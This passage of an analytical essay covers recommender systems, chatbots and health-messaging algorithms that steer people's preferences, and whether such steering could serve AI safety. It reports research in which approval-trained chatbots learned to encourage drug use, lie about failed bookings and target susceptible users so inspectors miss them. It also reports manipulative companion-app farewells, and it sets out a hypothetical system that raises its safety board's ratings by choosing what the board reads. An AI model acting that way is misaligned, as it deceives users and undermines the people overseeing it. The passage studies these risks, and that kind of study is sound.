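Only the gains from reinforcement learning were statistically significant. In the first month, the learning system clearly beat the other two ways of choosing messages. By the second month, its lead over them had shrunk to about 140 steps, which could have been chance. Before the trial, Lee and colleagues had named four second-month comparisons as the main test, and none was significant. The 210-step advantage over no messages was not one of the four. The analysis covered only 7,711 people, 57% of those enrolled, because it required enough step data in every month, so it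 probably left out people who lost interest in the app.

Still, the first month gives some evidence that learning which message to send, and when, can matter more than sending messages at all. The survey-based rule did no better than chance, although behavioural scientists had designed it to address each person's obstacles to exercise. The effect was small, however, and steps rose by about 390 a day even in the group that received no messages, perhaps because people who join an exercise study already want to walk more.

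Results from smaller trials vary widely. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a 2026 review of timed prompts, combined four randomised trials and estimated a gain of 534 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −79 to 1,147. Seven of the trials it covers measured activity immediately after a prompt, and four of these found an increase while three found no change.

Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* that recent evidence suggests whether people stay active depends more on how they feel about exercise than on short bursts of it. The HeartSteps team now plans to change its objective, so that its next learning system aims to improve those feelings and pairs its suggestions with something pleasant. If this works, people may keep up their walking after the suggestions stop, whereas most Pokémon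 Go players did not keep theirs up. But the system would do this by changing what people enjoy, which is a deeper influence than a well-timed reminder.

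## Ranked feeds and chatbots: steering that follows from optimising engagement

The HeartSteps team would be deliberately changing what people enjoy. A system can also change people's tastes when nobody has asked it to, because the change raises its score. This can happen whenever what the system shows today affects what people click tomorrow, and its objective counts those clicks.

Suppose a video app has a user who likes cooking, football and old films. A recommender that follows these tastes shows a mix of all three and gets five clicks today and five tomorrow. Another shows almost only football gossip. The user finds this a little dull and clicks only four times today, but gets drawn into the gossip and clicks eight times tomorrow.

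| Recommender | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Narrowing | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Training on the total favours the second recommender, much as it favoured starting games in the ambulance example. Many systems discount later clicks. If a click tomorrow is worth γ times a click today, the totals are 5 + 5γ and 4 + 8γ, and narrowing gives the higher total when γ is above one third.

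A change in a user's tastes can increase engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out that a service may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that people with strong tastes can click more than people with mild ones. They use the term "induced preference shift" for a change in what people want caused by the system's own actions.

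Commercial recommenders use objectives that count later visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes one for Related Pins, Pinterest's display of similar images. The ideal objective rewards the system if the user returns within a set time, and the working version uses proxy signals for this. Developers can also train a recommender against simulated users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) used the logs of 2.5 million users to build a model that predicts whether someone will like, share, save or dislike the next item, and used the predictions as the reward. A retention objective doesn't prove that a system changes tastes, because people also return to a service they find useful.

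### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives this effect its general name. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in the people or data it meets. A news recommender can cause one by changing what its readers like, or by changing who its readers are, if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away. Some of these shifts are welcome. When a collision alarm works well, drivers brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen, which changes the alarm's own data.

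A system can have an incentive without acting on it. If a recommender learns only from whether the current reader clicks the current article, it may never learn to change its audience, even if doing so would bring more clicks. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they found that changing the training method can reveal it even when the objective stays the same.

They showed this with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice:

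| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers a learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner trained to maximise only its current-round score should therefore defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to cooperate every time scored 0 per round, while a steady defector scored −0.5. The cooperators were therefore copied, and cooperation spread among learners that were supposed to ignore future rounds.

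The same thing happened in a simulated news service. Readers grew more interested in any topic they were shown, and those who liked their articles came back more often. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the results can't be used to estimate how fast real readers change, but they do show that the choice of training method can speed up the drift. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a company that tested a weak prototype could miss it.

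### Counting only today's clicks

An obvious remedy is to reward only immediate clicks. In the video example, this sets γ to zero, and the honest recommender then gets five clicks to the other's four.

Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that a short horizon is hard to guarantee. If a company trains every version of its recommender on immediate clicks but each month keeps the version with the best retention figures, it has added an outer loop that can select for versions that change users, just as population-based training did. Even without an outer loop, one standard learning method set to ignore the future kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It repeated its choices so often that it credited the present choice with rewards that the previous one had earned.

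The researchers tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets any later reward its actions produce. This mostly worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but failed in the news simulation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran that simulation and found that swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end. Swapping had made the recommendations more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows readers their favourite topic more often.

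A short horizon also doesn't prevent accidental effects. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, a recommender that optimised only for immediate engagement still shifted users towards the same tastes as a long-horizon one did, though less strongly.

### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies forecast how a recommender will change people's tastes before they launch it. A model trained on records of what people were shown and what they chose infers how each person's tastes develop. The model then simulates each person's choices under the new recommender, adding each choice to the person's history before predicting the next.

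A forecast doesn't reveal whether a change is bad, so the researchers compare it with two kinds of change they are willing to trust. One is no change at all. The other, which they call a natural shift, is how a person's tastes would develop if the recommendations were random. For every item a user picks, the method asks how much the same person would have enjoyed it with their original taste and with their natural one. The training score becomes

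score = E(actual taste) + ν₁ × E(original taste) + ν₂ × E(natural taste)

where E is the engagement that the chosen items would bring from a person with that taste, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the two comparisons.

Suppose the video user's original taste would have produced only two clicks on tomorrow's football gossip, and that the natural taste is the same as the original. With equal weights, the narrowing recommender scores 12 + 6 + 6 = 24, and the honest one scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30.

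Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift them towards those tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement, actual taste | Engagement, original taste | Engagement, natural taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

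Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by giving people things that their earlier selves would, on balance, not have liked. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the short-horizon recommender's figure. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

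These figures come from a test in which the researchers knew the users' true tastes. When they relied on the learned model instead, it made the unpenalised recommender look safer than it was, though it still ranked the recommenders correctly. With real people, researchers would not know the true tastes and so could not check the model against them. The method also needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and a wrong assumption would distort every forecast.

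The list of trusted changes raises a deeper difficulty. Someone who learns to love opera because a recommender kept suggesting it has moved away from both their original and their natural taste, so the method penalises the change. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a consequence of being cautious. Which preferences should count is partly a question of consent.

### Taking the gain out of a changed taste

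Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the incentive to change users' tastes without acting on the tastes themselves. Today's videos can affect tomorrow's clicks by changing the user's taste or by bringing the user back because the app was good. A path-specific objective counts the second effect but not the first. It does this by scoring tomorrow's videos against the taste the user would have had under some default, such as random recommendations or no change. In the example, the narrowing recommender then gets 4 + 2 = 6 clicks and the honest one gets 10.

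Unlike the penalty, this objective does not reward the recommender for keeping people as they are. If a user takes up cycling because of a friend, the recommender can start suggesting cycling videos, but it would gain nothing from causing that interest itself.

In the news simulation, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, but they didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to change tastes is enough only where tastes are "stable", meaning that a system without that incentive is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live with influences from many directions.

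The objective is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe a user who has watched today's videos but whose taste developed as if they hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effect the objective is supposed to maximise. A developer has to rely on a model of the user, and errors in that model cause errors in the score.

### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

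Carroll, Farquhar and their colleagues worked with simulated users. Field experiments have mostly tested the more basic question of whether a feed changes people at all.

In the Facebook emotion experiment, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014, the emotional tone of users' posts shifted in the same direction as that of their feeds. The effect was so small that only a sample as large as the experiment's 689,003 people could have detected it. It was also an effect on the words people used, which are a poor guide to what they want.

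Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta tested whether changes to Facebook and Instagram affected people's political attitudes. As Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, one experiment put posts in chronological order, and others reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements. None had a detectable effect on political attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The chronological feed did change what people saw and made them use the platforms less.

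Piccardi and colleagues (2025) got a different result on X, formerly Twitter. They used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), affective polarisation fell when these posts moved down the feed and rose when they moved up. Stray and colleagues report that ten days with fewer such posts narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that the order of a feed can affect feelings, but the researchers chose which posts to move, and a system that maximises engagement might move others.

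Milli and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking. Stray and colleagues report that users in the audit felt angry or sad when they viewed the political tweets the platform recommended. So a feed can get high engagement from posts that leave people feeling worse. However, the audit recorded reactions to posts, and people can react angrily to a post without any change in their tastes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization* reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement led to more polarised audiences and more reading of extreme content.

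### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a platform's own algorithm shifts opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, chosen at random. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with asterisks marking statistically significant ones.

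| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. Among those who switched it on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. As a result, even in chronological order, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the feeds of people who had been given the algorithm. People who switched it off kept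 following the same accounts as before.

This could explain the null results of 2020. Those experiments turned off an algorithm that people had used for years, so it could already have shaped whom they followed. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The people who switched the algorithm on had earlier made the effort to choose a chronological feed, so they may differ from everyone else. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality. They also didn't switch the algorithm on for one group and later switch it off again, which would have directly tested whether the new opinions lasted.

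It is also unclear how far the shift followed from optimising engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which is what an engagement objective would produce. Conservative activists may have risen in the feed because their posts drew reactions. Elon Musk's preferences may also matter, as Gauthier and colleagues note, although an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

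The effects were small by the usual conventions, as one of the researchers told PsyPost, a psychology news site. An effect of 0.12 puts the average person who switched the algorithm on ahead of about 55% of the comparison group. The researcher added that people have used such feeds for years, while the study lasted seven weeks. Years of exposure could produce a larger effect, or the effect could level off once people have found the accounts they like. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly while political identity takes much longer to change. If that is right, Farquhar and colleagues' hope that political beliefs are stable is more realistic for party loyalty than for opinions on current issues.

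### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment that used feeds to steer people on purpose. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Five groups each had a different algorithm. One algorithm, for example, moved compassionate or curious posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

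Across the five algorithms, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly participants felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, which Stray and colleagues compare to reversing about two and a half years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. They found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

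The effect might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, since politicians and journalists would have a reason to post differently. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and people mostly read social media on their phones. On the other hand, participants had agreed to install the extension and keep it for at least a week, and most didn't answer the final survey.

The changes in time spent do not fit a simple account of engagement. Users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, as one would expect if the platforms' rankings were already good at holding attention. But they spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X. If outsiders can increase the time people spend on X with a feed designed for another purpose, X's own ranking was not getting as much time from these users as it could. The theory describes what perfect optimisation would favour, and real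 recommenders may fall well short of that.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can face the same incentive as a feed. Its developers may train it on users' thumbs-up ratings, which a reply can earn either by being good or by manipulating the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, a second model supplied the users' ratings, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

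Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence when the user wanted encouragement. When its booking tool failed, a booking assistant learned to say that the reservation had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it.

In those first tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then ran the therapy conversations with a group of users in which only 2% did so. The chatbot learned to pick out those users and gave the others sensible advice, because treating the two groups differently gets more approval. If 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of good advice, giving everyone good advice gets 980 thumbs up, while giving each group the response it prefers gets 1,000. Some of the simulated users' descriptions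 implied that they were gullible, which made them easier to pick out, but the researchers report that the result also held without such hints.

This makes the behaviour hard to catch. If 2% of users are susceptible, an inspector who tried 50 ordinary conversations would have about a 36% chance of meeting none of them. The chatbot trained with that share of susceptible users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of their trips instead of lying about the booking.

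Most of these conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. A short horizon would therefore not prevent the harm, because the chatbot is rewarded for the harmful reply itself. With such short conversations, the experiment also doesn't test whether chatbots slowly change people's tastes. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce clearly more harm.

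The study is best read as evidence about older models, because it used small models from 2024 (Google's Gemma 2, in sizes up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly) and no replication with models from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a developer's account of a chatbot in public use, provides the nearest recent evidence. The team built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs up, and found it unsafe to optimise the chatbot directly for those predictions. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the thumbs-up prediction rewarded flattery. Users also tended to skip the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, so the prediction favoured long answers over useful questions.

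The developers kept these predictions as one of several scores for choosing among candidate replies. This still optimises for the predictions, though less strongly than training on them directly. The developers' account supports the first part of Williams and colleagues' argument, that real ratings reward the wrong things, but it doesn't show that a chatbot in public use has learned to single out susceptible people.

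### Companion apps and saying goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and they stand to lose the user's attention when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used GPT-4o to play a human user on several apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. GPT-4o chatted for a while and then said it was leaving. The study sorted the apps' manipulative replies into six types. In one type, the chatbot implied that it would be hurt if the user left. In another, it asked questions to pressure the user into replying.

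A language model played the user in this part of the work, so the results show what the apps send but not how people respond. They also don't show why the apps send these replies. A company may have trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, or deliberately written a clingy character. The model may also have learned the behaviour from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. To distinguish these causes, an auditor would need to see the training objective and compare the chatbot's farewells before and after training on engagement.

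### Whether the changes last

The evidence for lasting change in what people want is weak. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders shift preferences in harmful ways in practice. The newer feed experiments measured opinions and feelings rather than preferences, and only while the feed was still in place. Stray and colleagues argue that six months is long enough for users to settle into a new feed, so the effect can continue for as long as the feed does, but people might return to their old attitudes a month after removing the extension.

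The follow lists on X are the best sign of a more durable effect, but they are ambiguous because an account stays on the list until the user unfollows it. Some of the people who followed a new activist may have come to want that kind of post, while others may have lost interest and never unfollowed.

A platform could test this by randomly assigning new users to two recommenders that differ only in whether their objective counts later visits. After six months, it could empty everyone's follow lists, give them all the same feed, and wait a few more months before offering a free choice of topics. If the group whose recommender counted later visits still chose from a narrower range than the other group, the objective would have changed their tastes. Outside researchers can't easily run this experiment, because a browser extension can rearrange a feed but can't change the objective on which the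 platform trains its system.

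## Whether steering could serve safety goals

HeartSteps uses a learning system to get people walking, and Koster and colleagues' planner kept a shared pool of resources from running out. Both serve public safety in the broad sense that includes health, traffic and shared resources. A government might also want to steer people to reduce the dangers of AI itself, so that fewer people build or release dangerous systems and more people oversee existing ones. Small changes in many people's behaviour are enough for a health programme to succeed, but they may not prevent an AI disaster, which one person could cause by releasing a dangerous system.

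### The case for steering

Suppose the operators of a website where programmers share AI models want fewer programmers to release models that could help someone make a biological weapon. They could rank models that have passed a safety test higher in search results, give the makers of those models free computing time, and introduce new programmers to colleagues who test carefully. The test would be voluntary, and a programmer who skipped it would lose some downloads, a small penalty compared with a fine or a ban.

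If the new ranking drives programmers to a rival, the site can also change it the same day, while a parliament may take years to amend a law. The ranking reaches users in every country, not just the one where a law applies. Staff can revise the test as they learn more, whereas legislators have to define a dangerous model before anyone can enforce the law. These are serious advantages if a catastrophe could happen before legislators respond.

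In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) make part of this case for public goals. They recommend systems that direct scarce help to the people it will influence most, in fields from food aid to wildlife protection. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) offer some support on AI risks, although most of their paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, warns that AI could take away people's control over their lives. They suggest in a footnote that AI systems which choose people's goals for them might be safer than systems that pursue the goals people choose. They don't develop the idea, and choosing people's goals is a much stronger form of steering than a website's ranking.

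### Choosing whom to call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many stop listening, and about 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but ARMMAN has too few workers to call everyone. In April 2022 it began using an algorithm called SAHELI to choose whom to call, and Verma and colleagues report that the system has served over 350,000 mothers.

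The algorithm looks for women whose behaviour a call would change. Suppose three women have stopped listening:

| Woman | Chance of listening next week without a call | Chance with a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Bina | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| Charu | 5% | 7% | 2 points |

SAHELI ranks women by a number called the Whittle index, whereas a system that just called the women most likely to stay away couldn't choose between Bina and Charu. If the planner earned a bonus for not calling a woman, her index would be the smallest bonus that made not calling her as attractive as calling her. If only next week counted, the index would be about 0.30 for Bina and 0.05 for Asha. The real calculation also counts later weeks, so it gives extra weight to a woman who would keep listening once she had returned.

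*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested an early version on 23,003 women over seven weeks. (A restless bandit is a problem of choosing among options that keep changing even when nobody acts on them.) No woman's record was long enough to show how she would respond to a call, so the researchers sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups with similar listening habits and matched each new woman to a group using details such as age, education and income.

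Each week, health workers called about 225 women from the algorithm's list and about 225 from a list in order of enrolment. A third group received only the calls they asked for. The researchers measured how far the number of listeners fell below its starting level and added up the shortfall over the seven weeks.

| Comparison | Reduction in lost listening | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm against no extra calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
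| Order of enrolment against no extra calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Algorithm against order of enrolment | 28.3% | 0.098 |

The last row is the fairest test of the algorithm because both groups got the same number of calls, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The absolute effect was also modest. The algorithm's calls prevented the loss of 622 weeks of listening, or about 0.4 weeks per call. In an average week, they raised the share of women who listened by about 1.2 percentage points, close to the 1.4 points that government nudge units achieved.

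Verma and colleagues describe a later trial with 9,000 women in which the choice of objective made a large difference. One version of the system learned to predict each woman's behaviour as accurately as possible, then ranked the women. It reduced the loss in listening by 10%. The other version learned whichever predictions led to the best call list, judged by past records, because accuracy is of little use for women who will not be called. It reduced the loss by 31%.

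Listening to messages is still only a step towards better health. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, ran a trial with 34,453 registered women in three cohorts. Interviewers later questioned 701 women who had taken a live call, and 850 whom the algorithm would have chosen from a group that got no calls. The paper highlights three results from the first two cohorts:

| Answer | Not called | Called | p-value |
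|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium pills | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron pills | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| "Correct" birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

These results are weaker than they look. The paper tabulates 22 questions, so chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05. The iron result misses that threshold, although the paper counts it as significant. The birth-weight question accepted only answers of 2.5 kilograms or more, so a mother who accurately reported a smaller baby would have scored zero. The called group included only women who had answered the health worker's call, while the comparison group included women who might not have answered. Women who answer such calls may be more likely to take their pills even without the call.

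The third cohort showed no significant difference between the groups. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these women already listened so often that calls could make little difference. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Verma and colleagues' summary of the project omits the null result.

The algorithm probably made scarce calls more effective at keeping women listening, and it may have improved their health. The method was also mild, because the women had agreed to receive calls, the health workers openly encouraged them to listen, and the algorithm only selected who got a call. Still, it disadvantaged women like Charu, who may need help most but rank last because a call would change little.

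### When one person is enough

If steering halves the number of women who skip their calcium pills, it removes about half the harm. The sums are very different when a single act can cause a catastrophe. If n people are each able to release a dangerous system, and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose steering halves each person's chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, a far larger effect than most nudges have.

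| People able to act | Each person's yearly chance | Chance that someone acts within a year | Average wait until someone acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.995% | about 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 99.3% | about 10 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | about 10 years |
| 100 | 0.05% | 4.9% | about 20 years |

With 10,000 people, halving each person's chance through steering gains about five weeks. Steering would have to cut each person's chance by about 99% to bring the yearly risk below 10%, and no steering experiment has come close to an effect of that size. With 100 people, the same halving gains about ten years, which could be long enough to develop a defence or pass a law.

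Reducing the number of people able to act therefore matters more than steering them. Controls on computing power or dangerous materials that cut the number from 10,000 to 100 would lower the yearly risk from near certainty to 9.5%, and steering could then halve the remaining risk.

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that steering affects everyone equally, and the people who most need stopping are unlikely to respond to a better search ranking. Suppose that one of the 100 is determined and has a 5% chance of acting, while the other 99 each have a 0.05% chance. The chance that at least one of them acts is about 9.6%. If steering halves the chance for the 99 but not for the determined person, the total falls only to about 7.3%.

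Steering can do more for oversight than for preventing a rare, deliberate act, because sometimes one person who speaks up is enough. Suppose 20 employees know about a dangerous fault and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 18%. If a simpler reporting form raises each person's chance to 2%, the total rises to 33%. An increase of one percentage point is a realistic average effect for a nudge.

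### Wrong objectives, other operators and lost trust

A steering system spreads its operator's mistakes. If one reviewer at the model-sharing site overlooks a dangerous ability, a few models get through, but if the site's safety test misses it, the ranking pushes every programmer towards models with the same flaw. The site can limit this risk by introducing changes gradually, keeping some users on the old ranking for comparison, and reversing course if something goes wrong. These safeguards work for a goal like getting people to listen to health messages, where results arrive every week, but less well for preventing a rare catastrophe, because the site may have no failures to learn from until it's too late. Reversing a change also doesn't always reverse its effects. On X, switching the algorithm off did not move people's opinions back.

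If a government builds a steering system to discourage dangerous research, its successor could use the same system to discourage protest. A defender can reply that companies already have such tools, so a public body that refuses to use them leaves them to others. This is partly true, but it also shows how much depends on who controls the technology. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes a point about persuasive AI that applies equally to steering: it could give power to whoever can afford the best systems or, if everyone can afford them, to the companies that decide what the systems will argue for. The paper adds that cheap access might instead help small charities compete with richer rivals. A public body could reduce the danger by publishing a simple rule, like the formula for the common pool, because outsiders could then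 see when somebody changed it.

Hidden steering also puts trust at risk. Suppose it gets 10,000 people in a large city to take a precaution, but its discovery would lead 50,000 to ignore the next evacuation warning. If taking the precaution and heeding the warning matter equally, the expected harm outweighs the benefit when the chance of discovery exceeds one in five. Safety agencies have a lot to lose because they depend on people believing them at once in an emergency.

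A safety agency could steer people openly, as Shirado and Christakis did in the groups that knew about the bots. If a ranking places tested models higher, a programmer who knows why still has a reason to run the test. The agency can do without methods that depend on secrecy.

### Steering the people who oversee the system

Gradual introduction, published rules and openness all depend on people who can notice a fault and correct it, but a system that shapes what those people want can stop them from correcting it.

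Suppose the model-sharing site has a safety board that rates its steering system every month, and the site trains the system to raise those ratings. If the system also selects the reports that board members read, it can raise its ratings by choosing ones that make failures seem unimportant. The ratings would rise whether or not the site had become safer, and board members would believe the scores they gave.

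*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, makes a broader version of this objection. It suggests that developers might get AI to do what people want, in a narrow sense, while persuasive systems still damaged society's ability to think about what it ought to want. It also argues that even a careful effort to make AI truthful could lock in the assumptions of the people who made it.

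Some recent evidence suggests that overseers would find this hard to resist. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems and human experts tried to change people's minds about policy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had made things up. The participants were members of the public in short conversations. A professional auditor with time to check each claim should do better, but one who relied on the feel of a conversation probably wouldn't.

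Employers, colleagues and newspapers all shape people's judgement, so defenders of steering can reply that no overseer is free from influence. But a newspaper doesn't adjust every page to raise one reader's approval of it. Defenders could better reply by proposing precautions. The site could stop the system from choosing what the board reads, have the board write its standards before the system starts, and appoint some members who never use the site. These precautions could protect a board of ten, but they would not protect voters from a system that steers the whole population, because nobody outside the system's influence would be left to judge it.

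### The agency-loss argument

Mitelut and colleagues extend this worry to every AI system that tries to give people what they want. Developers often aim for "intent-aligned" AI, which chooses the action it predicts people will approve of, given their goals. But like the recommender that narrowed its user's tastes, such a system can score better by making people's wishes simpler and easier to satisfy. It could do this without lying, seeking power or misunderstanding anyone.

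People might not notice being steered, because they can feel in control when they aren't. On one theory that Mitelut and colleagues draw on, the feeling arises when the result of an action matches what the brain predicted. If somebody else lifts your arm, there is no match and you know you didn't do it. But if somebody has changed your goal beforehand, you act on the new goal, get the result you expected and feel fully in control.

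They therefore want AI systems to protect agency as a separate objective, which they define through the goals open to a person. Each goal has a value, f(g), that depends on how much it would add to the person's well-being and whether the person could achieve it. A simple total of these values would allow a large gain in one goal to make up for the loss of another. To discourage this, they score an action by

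K = Σ U_i × f(g_i)

where f(g_i) is the value of goal i after the action, and U_i is 1 if that value has held steady or risen and a penalty factor ζ if it has fallen. The system then chooses the action with the highest sum of K and the ordinary reward. (A wider version adds up K over everyone the action affects.)

Suppose a person has two goals worth 10 each, and ζ is 0.5. An action that raises one goal to 15 and lowers the other to 6 increases the simple total from 20 to 21. The penalty multiplies the lowered goal by ζ, so the score is 15 + 0.5 × 6 = 18, and the action counts as a loss because 18 is less than the original 20.

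But the formula fails in the case it was meant for. If an action raises one goal to 21 and destroys the other, the score is 21 + 0.5 × 0 = 21, which is better than 20, because ζ multiplies a value that is already zero. Subtracting a penalty for lost value would fix this. If the penalty were half the loss, the action would score 21 − 5 = 16. A harder problem is that nobody could work out how each action affects every goal of every person. Mitelut and colleagues accept this and suggest that systems check their actions against basic human rights instead.

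A simulation illustrates the loss of options. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options that give the same average reward. Random events raise or lower the value the person places on each option, and over 10,000 choices the person keeps using all four. In a second version, an AI adviser recommends the option it predicts will be most valuable, and each recommendation slightly raises that option's value to the person. These increases are only 1/200 the size of the random changes, yet the person ends up choosing a single option almost every time.

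Small pushes can have a large effect if they consistently go the same way, whereas random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 pushes of one unit in random directions, a value will typically have moved about 100 units. The same number of pushes of only 1/200 of a unit, all in one direction, will move it 50 units. The adviser's pushes can add up in this way because it tends to push whichever option is already ahead. An adviser that knew only the person's original values still narrowed the choices, though less severely. A hard limit on how far the adviser could move the values preserved them much better.

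The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people value and that nothing counteracts this effect. Real people get bored, and their friends recommend other things. Mitelut and colleagues describe the loss of agency as a necessary result of optimisation, a much stronger claim than a simulation like this can support. Krueger and colleagues' work better supports the narrower claim that some training methods favour systems that change their users.

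The argument also needs care when the operator's aim is safety, because the steering may be meant to remove an option. Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, so losing the chance to release a dangerous model need not count as a loss of agency. But somebody then has to decide which goals promote well-being, and a steering system could influence that decision too.

A law against releasing such models also removes an option, but programmers who wanted to release one still know that they wanted to, and can campaign to change the law. If steering removes the wish itself, nobody will complain, even if the restriction was a mistake. That is a strong reason for a safety agency to change people's options or incentives rather than their wishes.

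### Whether open persuasion is enough

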